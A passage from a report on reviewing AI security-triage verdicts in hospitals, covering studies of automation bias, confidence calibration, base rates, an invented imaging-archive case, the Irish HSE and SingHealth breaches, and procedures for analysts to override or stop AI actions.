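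One of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another took 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, which was longer than that analyst's estimate for a routine ticket. Nobody timed the manual work, so the time saved is uncertain.

An earlier study, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), classified 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned commands, typically asking what one did, and 22% asked for help with writing. The analysts seldom asked for a decision, but GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems and so could not have investigated an alert. The study did not assess whether GPT-4's answers were right.

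Singh and colleagues recommend that investigation tools present evidence rather than recommendations. The Florida analysts tended to keep the research and change the judgement, which supports this advice. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) adds further support from interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as incident analysis.

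Analysts also need to check incident summaries written by AI. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested such summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*. Banstola and colleagues report that, in this study, summaries written by the AI alone often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors, while those written by analysts and the AI together could save effort and read better. Omissions are harder to find than factual errors because the reviewer has no statement to check.

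### A review procedure

These findings, together with the errors in the previous section, suggest six steps. None of the studies tested the whole procedure.

1. Read the original alert before the AI's conclusion.
2. Trace each claim to a source record.
3. Ask which searches came back empty, and whether the log source was connected.
4. Add local knowledge.
5. Judge the evidence, the verdict and the recommendation separately.
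6. Record the decision and the reason for it.

**An analyst should read the alert before the AI's verdict.** An analyst who has just read "routine maintenance" will tend to look for maintenance in the log. Reading the alert first takes a minute and lets the analyst note what evidence would show that the activity is harmless or an attack. The analyst can then check whether the AI looked for that evidence, which is the best chance of noticing an omission. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures such as delaying the AI's output reduced over-reliance, but with a risk that people then relied on it too little.

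An analyst can't always tell from the alert alone whether it reflects an attack. In ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues found three attack alerts whose log lines differed from those of harmless activity only in the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three.

The analyst should open the record behind each claim that supports the verdict and check that the record concerns the right machine, account and time. The analyst can save effort by first identifying which claims could be false without changing the verdict, and checking those last.

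The Florida study shows two ways a claim can fail. In one ticket, the Companion named a specific web address as suspicious that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. In the malware ticket, the page was real but gave general background on the malware, and nothing connected it to the machine in the alert, so an analyst who only confirmed that the page existed would have accepted the error.

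*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging an AI's suggestions as one would a colleague's, by asking for evidence. That is a sensible minimum, but an AI can invent a web address and write it into a report, which few colleagues would do. Its claims therefore also need checks that most people would not think to make of a colleague's, such as whether a web address is real.

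An empty search is weak support for dismissing an alert until the analyst knows what the AI searched for, where and over what period. The quickest test is a control search for something that must be in the same log, such as any record from that machine on that day. If the control search also finds nothing, the log is probably disconnected or the AI used the wrong name.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let w be the probability that the log was working and the AI searched it correctly, and let r be the probability that an attack would then have left a record that the search would find. If harmless activity would never produce such a record, an empty result multiplies the odds of an attack by

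1 − w × r

If the log was working and r = 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. If there is only an even chance that the log was working, they fall to 0.55 of what they were. If the log was disconnected, w is zero and the odds don't change.

Even AIDA had trouble with empty searches. Only 10 of its 225 investigations of attack alerts included one, but it wrongly dismissed four of those 10 alerts, more than half of its seven misses. A hospital should insist that any product it buys records empty results separately from failed searches, as AIDA does. For some old medical devices, the control search will always come back empty because nobody collects their logs. The analyst then has to rely on other evidence or treat the alert as uncertain.

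Analysts should add their local knowledge when they check an AI verdict. The maintenance calendar and similar records hold some of this knowledge, but much of it is unrecorded. For example, analysts know which supplier always forgets to book its visits, but may never have thought to write it down.

An analyst who dismisses an alert because "suppliers often work at night" would clear many harmless logins, but would also clear an intruder using a supplier's password. "This supplier booked this job for tonight" is better evidence because it applies to one event and somebody can confirm it. The Florida analysts relied on a general explanation when they reasoned about student tunnels. They were probably right in most of the 15 tickets, but the same reasoning would have helped an attacker who used a tunnel on that campus. In a hospital, where the stakes are higher, the analyst should telephone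 the person responsible, using a number that the hospital already holds. A contractor's analyst needs a list of such people and permission to call them at night.

The analyst should ask separately whether the facts are right, whether they support the verdict, and whether the recommended action makes sense, because the AI can be right on one question and wrong on the next. In two Florida tickets, the analyst agreed that the activity was malicious but deleted the recommendation because someone had already disabled the user or a system had already dropped the traffic. It can also be right to escalate an alert while the verdict is still uncertain.

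**Recording the decision.** Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, drew up a checklist for SOC reports from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners, none of whom said they monitored a hospital. By their criteria, a good report opens with a clear conclusion and gives concrete next actions in order of priority. It also sets out the evidence, methods, assumptions and the affected machine's purpose in enough detail for another person to review the judgement.

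When an AI has taken part, the record should also include its original verdict, any change the analyst made and the reason, and any remaining doubts. In 26 of the Florida tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty before closing the alert as benign. Closing the alert may have been correct, but a colleague who sees the same activity later would want to know that the evidence was incomplete.

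Analysts can't examine every alert equally closely, but they can use the verdict to decide what to check. A malicious verdict depends on findings the AI reports, so a short review is best used to trace them. With a benign verdict, the likelier problems are searches that returned nothing and local knowledge the AI lacked, because the verdict often depends on what the AI did not find.

### Reading a confidence score

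Many products attach a score such as "95% confidence" to a verdict, and the analyst first has to know what it measures. It might be the probability that the alert comes from an attack, or the probability that the verdict is correct. For a benign verdict, these two probabilities add up to 100%, so 95% confidence that the alert is benign leaves a 5% chance of an attack. AIDA's score measures how strongly the evidence supports the proposed verdict, and nothing in the design makes it a probability.

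A score is calibrated if it matches how often the verdicts turn out to be right. Among all verdicts with a score of 90%, about 90% should be correct:

P(verdict is correct | score = c) = c

A SOC can check this by grouping past verdicts by score and counting how many were right. The figures below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
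| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 95% | 700 | 595 | 85% |

This AI is overconfident, especially when its confidence scores are highest. The gaps between its confidence and its accuracy are 2, 5 and 10 percentage points, and the average across all 1,000 verdicts, called the expected calibration error, is 8.2 points. Verdicts with higher scores are still right more often, so an analyst could use the scores to decide what to read first, but should treat a score of 95% as an 85% chance of being right.

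A well-calibrated score can still be useless. If one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, a program that labels every alert "benign, 99.9% confidence" is perfectly calibrated and misses every attack. A SOC should therefore check escalations and dismissals separately and look at how many attacks the AI missed.

One wrong verdict can't show that a confidence score is badly calibrated. AIDA's Strategist was 95% confident in its mistake about the mail logins, but one in 20 verdicts with a well-calibrated score of 95% would be wrong. An objection from a separate reviewer may be more informative. AIDA's Adversary scores the strength of its challenge. In Tsegai and colleagues' main test, that score was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the Judge correctly overturned the proposal, and at most 0.2 in the other 1,216. But the Judge saw these scores before deciding, so they may have influenced the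 outcomes they appear to predict.

### How many escalations are real

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so a precision figure from a test can badly mislead a hospital. In a test where 18% of the alerts came from attacks, AIDA caught 218 of 225 attack alerts (96.9% recall) and escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless ones (about 1.2%). About 95% of its escalations were real attacks.

Suppose instead that a hospital has 100,000 alerts and one in 1,000 comes from an attack. There are then 100 attack alerts, of which AIDA would escalate about 97. It would also escalate about 1,173 of the 99,900 harmless alerts. The share of escalations that are real is

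97 ÷ (97 + 1,173) ≈ 7.6%

or roughly 8%. The AI is as good as before, but about 12 of every 13 escalations are now false alarms. If only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, the share would be about 0.8%. Ndichu and colleagues credit the researcher Axelsson with formalising this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for alert triage more than two decades ago.

The calculation assumes that AIDA's two rates would hold in the hospital, which is doubtful. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from web scanning, and none of the harmless ones came from ward workstations or infusion pumps. The false-alarm rate is also based on only 12 cases. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2%, in which case between roughly 5% and 13% of escalations would be real.

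An 8% chance of an attack is high, although an analyst who knows only that 8% of escalations are real might start to ignore them. The chance was 0.1% before the AI examined the alert, so the escalation raised it about 76-fold. The 8% figure is also far above the threshold of about 0.1% in the earlier example. The analyst should treat an escalation as a good reason to investigate, and should not be surprised when the cause is harmless.

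Further evidence changes the probability. A chance of 7.6% equals odds of about 1 to 12. Suppose a matching maintenance booking is 50 times as likely to exist for a harmless alert as for an attack. Finding one would lower the odds to about 1 to 600, or 0.2%, as long as the AI had not already used the booking in its verdict. Confirming by telephone that the engineer is at work would lower them further.

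Confidence scores need the same correction. If a score is well calibrated on ALERT-BENCH, 95% of the alerts it rates "95% likely to be an attack" are attacks. In the hospital, an alert with equally strong evidence would have only about an 8% chance of being an attack, because attacks are much rarer there. A vendor that advertises a calibrated score should therefore be able to say what share of its test alerts came from attacks.

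By contrast, AIDA is almost always right when it dismisses an alert. In the same 100,000 alerts, it would dismiss about 98,730, and three of those dismissals would be wrong, or one in 32,000. An analyst could read dismissals for years without finding a mistake, so personal experience is a poor guide to whether they are safe.

### An invented case: a login to the imaging archive

At 02:40 on a Tuesday, an equipment supplier's support account logs in to a hospital's imaging archive, the system that stores X-rays and scans and sends them to doctors' screens. A detection rule for supplier logins outside office hours raises an alert. The AI investigates and returns a benign verdict with 92% confidence, on the grounds that the supplier is carrying out routine maintenance, with no failed logins or unusual data transfers. It recommends dismissing the alert.

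The night analyst opens the alert before reading the AI's verdict. The alert gives the account, the time and the outside address of the connection. The analyst notes two possible explanations, that the supplier's engineer is at work or that an intruder has the engineer's password. A successful login fits both, but a booked job or a login from the supplier's usual address would favour the engineer.

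The analyst then checks the AI's justification and finds no record to support "routine maintenance". The log shows whose account logged in but not who was using it, and the AI never searched for a maintenance booking. Its verdict depends entirely on two searches, which found no failed logins and no large transfers out of the archive.

As a control, the analyst repeats the login search but includes successful logins. The search should return at least the 02:40 login, but it returns nothing because the archive uses a different name for the support account. Under that name, the SIEM has the 02:40 login and 11 others from the previous three months. Those earlier logins were all during office hours and from a different outside address. The SIEM still has no failed logins, but an intruder who already had the password would not have needed to guess it.

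To check the transfer search, the analyst looks for any network traffic from the archive since midnight. The emergency department views scans all night, so there should be thousands of records, but there are none. The last record is from 18:10 the previous evening, when the traffic log evidently stopped reaching the SIEM. The AI's search would therefore have found nothing even if the archive had sent every scan it holds to an outside address.

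The maintenance calendar has no entry for the archive. The supplier's contract requires its engineers to call the hospital's service desk before they connect, and the desk has no record of a call. The on-call imaging manager isn't aware of any fault. The analyst phones the supplier on the number in the contract. The operator can't find an open job but promises that an engineer will call back.

The evidence no longer supports a benign verdict, so the analyst changes it to uncertain. It doesn't prove an attack, because the engineer may have forgotten to call and the supplier may have changed its internet connection. The AI's 92% confidence doesn't justify dismissing the alert. Even if the score is a calibrated probability, it leaves an 8% chance of an attack on a system full of patient records, which is far too high to dismiss, and if it isn't calibrated, the analyst can't rely on it.

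The analyst could wait for the engineer to call back, but an intruder could copy a great many scans in the meantime, and a needless escalation would cost only some of a colleague's time. At 03:04 the analyst escalates the alert. Disconnecting the archive would affect patients, so the analyst leaves that decision to the people who take over the case and writes them this note:

> I escalated this alert as uncertain. The AI's verdict was benign (routine maintenance), which I could not confirm. A supplier account logged in to the imaging archive at 02:40 from an address not seen in the past three months. There was no booking or call to the service desk, and the imaging manager did not know about the login. The AI searched for logins under the wrong account name. We have no archive traffic logs since 18:10, so we cannot tell whether data is leaving. The supplier's engineer is due to call back.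 We urgently need to find out whether the session is still open and restore the traffic log.

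## Why human reviewers miss AI errors

The night analyst in the imaging archive case rejected the AI's benign verdict after repeating its searches and phoning the supplier. But in experiments, many trained people accept an AI's wrong answer. Analysts also miss attacks when they work without AI, so a fair test compares reviewers who see a wrong AI verdict with analysts who judge the same material unaided.

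### Security analysts given wrong verdicts

Few researchers have run that test in security. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls studies of how signals such as confidence scores affect analysts' escalation decisions "scant". The most useful experiment, Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), involved 167 security analysts and an agent that sorts suspicious emails. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

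Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could open a short written justification. A third group of 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with the suspicious ones first, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono planted errors in its verdicts. Each queue included one malicious email labeled harmless, with a justification borrowed from a similar harmless email, and one harmless email labeled malicious. He told the second group that the agent's malicious verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its other verdicts about 95%.

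| Email and agent's verdict | Error | Analysts with AI | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct verdict | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrong verdict | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correct verdict | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrong verdict | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |

A false "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack (p = 0.001). Correct verdicts on harmless emails cut false alarms by more than half (p = 0.009). The other two differences were not statistically significant.

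Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Each analyst saw only one false malicious verdict, and by a rough calculation, that verdict could have raised the share who judged the email malicious by as much as 25 percentage points. The control group also judged almost half of these emails malicious without any prompting, so analysts evidently already found them suspicious.

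The order of the emails may explain part of the 46%. Analysts with AI saw the wrongly cleared email among 19 harmless ones, while the control group saw all the emails in random order. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the AI group but without the AI's verdicts. Its results on the planted errors could have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono does not report them.

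Bono recommends that analysts review only the emails the agent considers malicious, because they will usually agree with its other verdicts anyway. But his figures suggest that this could let more attacks through. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent recognises 80. Analysts would confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If they also reviewed the 20 that the agent had cleared, they would catch 54% of them, or about 11 more. That would bring the total to about 81, close to the control group's 79%. In Bono's analysis, the difference between 79% and 70% was not statistically significant. The AI saved the analysts many false alarms but did not help them catch more attacks.

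### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, draws its explanation from aviation research, which suggested that people given an automated cue put less effort into finding and weighing other information. An analyst with this bias may fail to act on a real attack that the AI labeled benign, or may follow a wrong recommendation and do something harmful, such as isolating a healthy server.

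This may explain why Bono's analysts handled "malicious" and "not malicious" verdicts so differently. A malicious verdict came with something to check, such as a suspicious link. Analysts with AI spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (Bono's table labels these figures as seconds, but only minutes fit the totals.) A verdict of "not malicious" typically reported that the agent had found nothing, which is much harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that clinicians also defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

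The clearest trial with language models tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

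Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted it.

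These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those errors didn't worsen performance on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better alone. Some of the loss may have come from not getting good advice rather than from getting bad advice.

Clinical studies suggest that wrong AI advice can mislead human reviewers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. Experience only partly protects against this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80%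 to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The effect probably runs in the same direction in a SOC, since Bono found the same thing with security analysts, but its size is probably different. The doctors in the 2025 trial had the facts of each case, while an analyst can search for more but may find that the logs were not kept. Half of the trial's cases contained an error, whereas a deployed AI may be wrong so rarely that an analyst stops expecting errors. Bono's 46% is a better guess for a SOC, but it comes from emails that an analyst can read in full, and few infusion pump alerts are that easy to judge.

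Human reviewers can also catch AI errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. The paper reports that cardiologists who oversaw the model usually caught these details, and that doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. Many of the invented details were about a scan or a patient, so the cardiologist could check them against the file. A security analyst can likewise check a claim against the log record it cites.

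### Alert fatigue

An analyst with alert fatigue may never read the evidence closely enough for automation bias to matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites about alerts in patient-record systems, such as warnings of drug interactions. The doctors did not notice some alerts at all. They recognised others by their title or colour and closed them without reading the rest. They had once read and considered these alerts, but after enough irrelevant ones they responded from habit.

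Many of the doctors who recognised alerts by their colour did not feel fatigued, because doing so takes little effort. A SOC manager who asks whether the team feels overwhelmed may therefore be told no. A change of role or a mistake sometimes broke the doctors' habit, but the habit tended to return.

Interviews can't show how many important alerts the doctors missed, and a drug warning differs from a security alert because the doctor usually knows the patient. Still, security analysts take similar shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues list using blanket rules to suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and trusting the detection tool's severity score too much. All three help an attacker whose activity triggers only low-severity alerts.

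They also propose a way to measure the decline. If Q(t) is the share of alerts an analyst classifies correctly after t hours of a shift, the loss of quality is

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

A security operations center (SOC) could set limits on this loss, on false alarms, and on the share of alerts that nobody judges. The cited evidence for a decline in analysts' decisions comes from what analysts and practitioners said about their own work, which is not enough to assume that the decline follows a particular curve.

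AI triage can relieve this kind of fatigue by closing harmless alerts before an analyst sees them. But if the analyst must approve each closure, they end up reviewing many similar AI verdicts instead of many similar alerts.

### Rare attacks

People also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as screening X-rays of baggage, where people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Analysts in a SOC probably have a similar problem, since they may review thousands of harmless alerts between attacks.

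Part of the problem is a sensible adjustment to the wrong goal. Let p be the base rate, and let the likelihood ratio be how many times more probable the evidence is if the alert comes from an attack than if it is harmless. The earlier rule, to escalate when dismissal has the higher expected cost, then becomes

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (C_review ÷ C_miss)

where C_review and C_miss are again the costs of a needless review and a missed attack. With one attack in 1,000 alerts, an analyst who treats both errors as equally bad would need evidence 999 times more probable under an attack. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the threshold falls to about 1. A manager who praises analysts for the share of alerts they close correctly is therefore rewarding them for missing attacks.

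Feedback makes this worse because a needless escalation soon brings an explanation from a colleague, while a wrong dismissal may produce no response for weeks. When attacks are this rare, an analyst who approved all of AIDA's dismissals without reading them would have an almost perfect record. Some SOCs plant test alerts to make rare errors visible.

### Time pressure

An analyst who has to approve 240 verdicts in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, even without breaks. At ten minutes each, about the median for one of the main users in the South Florida field study, the analyst could properly review only 48. The analyst would have to leave the other 192 waiting or skim all 240.

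Under that pressure, reviewers tend to choose the quickest response. If accepting a verdict takes one click and overriding it requires a written explanation, acceptance becomes the default whatever the evidence. The junior doctors in Newton and colleagues' study described quickly dismissing alerts that interrupted another task. A clinician who dismisses an alert is usually rejecting the computer's advice, but for an analyst reviewing an AI's benign verdicts, the quick response is to accept them.

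No experiment described here isolates the effect of time. In the 2025 trial, both groups of doctors had the same 75 minutes, and Bono paid all his analysts for a combination of speed and accuracy. A useful experiment would give analysts the same wrong verdicts, with either two minutes or ten to review them.

### Rejecting sound advice

Reviewers also miss attacks when they reject correct AI verdicts. In Bono's trial, analysts with AI rejected 12% of correct malicious verdicts and 14% of correct verdicts on harmless emails. The agent in the earlier example recognised 80 of 100 malicious emails. At the 12% rate, analysts would dismiss about 10 of those 80. They would also accept the wrong verdict on about 9 of the 20 that the agent missed, so they would miss about as many attacks by rejecting correct verdicts as by accepting wrong ones.

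The analysts without AI missed 18% of the same malicious emails, so the agent did not cause these errors and may have prevented a few. But a SOC could easily increase such errors by training its analysts only to distrust the AI.

A trial with 50 American doctors shows how little doctors can gain from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of them a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

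The doctors may have rejected correct suggestions from the model, or they may have asked it poor questions and never received correct suggestions. *Tool to teammate*, a later study prompted by these results, notes that researchers proposed that the doctors lacked skill in prompting. An agent that investigates alerts without being prompted would avoid that problem, but the analyst could still reject a correct answer.

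### How warnings went astray in Ireland

In two attacks on health services, people handled warnings without AI triage. In both, staff or contractors noticed signs of the attack in time to limit the damage.

In the early hours of 14 May 2021, attackers encrypted systems across Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the independent review commissioned by the HSE board, traces the attack back eight weeks to 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet sent by email. The attackers first broke into HSE servers on 7 May and then moved into seven hospitals, which PwC identifies only by letter.

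| Date | Warning | Response | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, tools common among ransomware groups, on the first infected computer | The software was in monitor mode and blocked nothing; the HSE opened no investigation | Nobody acted, and it is unclear whether anyone noticed |
| 10 May | Hospital C's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on two systems | The hospital asked its security provider, which said the risk was low because the software had dealt with the threat | Staff noticed and asked, but got false reassurance |
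| 12 May | The HSE's security provider emailed about alerts on two servers | The HSE ran the scans that the provider requested | Staff acted, but too narrowly |
| 12–13 May | Hospital A asked the HSE about two suspicious network addresses | The HSE found that they belonged to its own servers but concluded that the activity had started at Hospital A | Staff investigated but misread the evidence |
| 13 May | The provider reported threats that nobody had dealt with on at least 16 systems since 7 May | The security team asked the server team to restart the servers | Staff passed on the warning but chose the wrong action |

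Only the first warning may have gone unnoticed. Hospital C's provider wrongly believed that the antivirus software had quarantined the malicious files, which it could have checked. An analyst can make the same mistake by accepting an AI's statement that "the threat was blocked" without checking it.

Two other organisations did better with similar warnings than the HSE, which dealt with its alerts machine by machine. Both treated the alerts as signs of a wider attack. Hospital A called in an incident response company, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewalls. PwC does not list it among the organisations where the attackers ran the ransomware. At Ireland's Department of Health, a security provider raised the alarm on 13 May. The department contacted the National Cyber Security Centre, and outside specialists installed software that blocked the ransomware on most of its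 systems.

The HSE had no single person responsible for cybersecurity and no written procedures for responding to an incident, according to The Stack. Thirty-one of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, and recovery took more than four months. More accurate assessments of alerts would have helped little unless someone had the authority and a procedure to act on them.

### How warnings went astray in Singapore

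The company Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS) ran the computers of SingHealth, a Singaporean group of public hospitals and clinics. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, attackers copied the personal data of 1.5 million patients and the medication records of 160,000 of them (Lim, 2019, *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated*). The attackers had been in the network since August 2017.

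The database administrators noticed unusual activity on 4 July and stopped it at once, according to *Hackers specifically and repeatedly targeted data on Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong* (2018). The copying had begun a week earlier.

The official inquiry found earlier missed chances. According to SecurityBrief Asia, some IT administrators had seen suspicious activity but did not realise it was a sophisticated attack, and nobody escalated it to the national Cyber Security Agency.

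The security staff who should have escalated the SingHealth breach failed to do so for different reasons, according to the inquiry's account in FutureFive's *Report on SingHealth breach condemns poor security practices*. The manager responsible for incident response held back from reporting it because he feared the scrutiny that would follow. The security officer for the hospital group did not understand the significance of what he had heard and left the decision to that manager.

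PortSwigger's *Inadequate staff training and cyber defenses were main cause of disastrous leak* reports that the inquiry considered the attackers skilled but believed the right response could have stopped them. In MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), the government commended the IT administrators who noticed the activity and followed it up.

The response manager could have used an AI's benign verdict as an excuse to wait. A malicious verdict might have made waiting harder, but only if somebody else could see it. Hindsight also makes these accounts seem more convincing than they should. A security team that has seen hundreds of false alarms has some reason to expect another, and neither inquiry can easily show how many similar warnings had turned out to be harmless.

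### Changing the review task

**Committing to a view first.** Analysts may defer less to the AI if they record a provisional judgement before seeing its verdict. The best evidence is a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that participants deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. Even the doctors did this, although their overall accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Bono's analysts lacked this protection because the verdict was on the screen where they made their decision.

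Doctors can form an opinion of a skin lesion from a photograph, but a security alert may contain too little information for an analyst to judge it. The analyst could instead note what evidence to look for, as in the first step of the review procedure. Doing this for 48 alerts at a minute each would take 48 minutes, a tenth of the shift. A full unaided investigation would take far longer, since Bono's control group averaged about 2.3 minutes even on emails. A SOC could reserve the first step for alerts on systems where a miss would do serious harm.

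If analysts have to justify agreeing with the AI as well as disagreeing, accepting its verdict is no longer the easier option. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 48 verdicts would take 24 minutes. None of the trials described here tested this requirement, and Newton and colleagues' interviews suggest how it could fail. One junior doctor said that nobody knew how to respond correctly to certain alerts, so "you just choose something that makes sense". Analysts given a menu of reasons would probably do the same. It would be better to have them name the record that supports the verdict, because a colleague can check that record.

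Explaining the AI's view in more detail may do harm. In the skin study, written explanations improved the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. An analyst needs to see evidence against the AI's verdict, such as a new login address or a search that found nothing.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a related remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

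The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together. The traffic light may account for most of the effect, because Bono gave his analysts general accuracy figures and they still missed 46% of the wrongly cleared attacks. The result may also be too optimistic for a SOC, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one they would make themselves. For example, if the traffic log is disconnected, all four models will lack the same evidence, and the light could still be green.

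The extra ratings take computing time, and the analyst also has to investigate each warning. If a fifth of the 48 alerts in a shift show red and each takes five more minutes, that adds about 50 minutes of work. This is a good use of time if the red lights pick out errors, but otherwise they become a new source of alert fatigue.

In Bono's trial, reviewers found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, mostly because they reviewed only the emails the agent had judged malicious. That figure assumes the agent makes no errors. When the agent was right about 80% of the time and a higher share of the emails were malicious, the gain was about threefold. Limiting review in this way also means that nobody sees the attacks the agent wrongly clears.

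Reviewing every dismissal would take a lot of analyst time. In the earlier example, AIDA dismissed about 98,730 of 100,000 alerts and was wrong about three. Reviewing those dismissals would take about 2,960 hours at 1.8 minutes each, the time Bono's analysts with AI spent on a harmless email. If analysts caught 54% of the errors, they would find one or two attacks, but they would probably catch a smaller share because attacks are so rare. A hospital with 50,000 alerts a month would need about nine full-time analysts just for these reviews.

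No study here tested different queue lengths to find the best limit. A hospital can start with the number of alerts its analysts can investigate properly in a shift, then reserve part of the shift for checking dismissed alerts on the systems where a missed attack would do the most harm. The SOC should record the remaining alerts as unreviewed, so that nobody assumes a person checked them.

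## Overriding the AI and approving action on clinical systems

A reviewer who spots an AI error also needs the authority to correct it, and on a clinical system the correction can affect patients. The night analyst in the imaging archive case could immediately change the AI's verdict from benign to uncertain without anyone's approval, but other people had to decide whether to disconnect the archive because doctors were using it.

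### Four kinds of override

Any analyst should be able to reopen an alert that the AI dismissed, immediately and without approval, because a needless reopening takes only a few minutes. A nurse's report that a ward computer is behaving oddly should be reason enough. The record should state why the AI dismissed the alert and what evidence contradicts its reasons, since the same fault may have affected other alerts. In the archive case, the AI searched under the wrong account name, so somebody should look for every earlier alert it dismissed after searching under that name. Logs expire, so an analyst who reopens an alert after several months may find nothing left to investigate.

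Lowering a verdict needs more care, because it can end the investigation of a real attack. It may also be the much more common kind of override, as it was in the South Florida field study. The analyst on shift can decide most of these cases alone, once the evidence supports a harmless explanation. For an alert on a clinical system or an administrator's account, a second person should agree. If nobody is free before morning, the alert can stay open as uncertain. The record should name the log entry, booking or phone call that supports the harmless explanation.

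An analyst can accept that an attack is real and still refuse the action the AI proposes. This decision belongs to whoever has the authority to approve the action. They should have a fixed time to answer, perhaps ten minutes, before the request passes to a deputy, and silence should never count as consent. If the software acts whenever nobody objects within five minutes, the human is on the loop, even if the hospital's policy calls it something else. The record should give the reason for refusing, whether the verdict stands, and what the SOC will do instead, because a refusal with no alternative lets the attack continue.

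Any analyst on shift should be able to stop an action under way, and stopping it has to take seconds. Suppose an agent is isolating 40 infusion pumps one at a time, and an analyst stops it after the sixth. The people who can approve isolating the pumps should then decide whether to reconnect those six, because reconnecting them lets the attacker back in if the attack is real. The record should list what the agent had done, what it still planned to do, and when each pump was reconnected.

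Stopping an agent mid-task can also make things worse. If it has disconnected the main imaging archive but hasn't yet switched doctors' screens to the backup copy, letting it finish may be the quickest way to restore access to the scans.

### How containment and delay can harm patients

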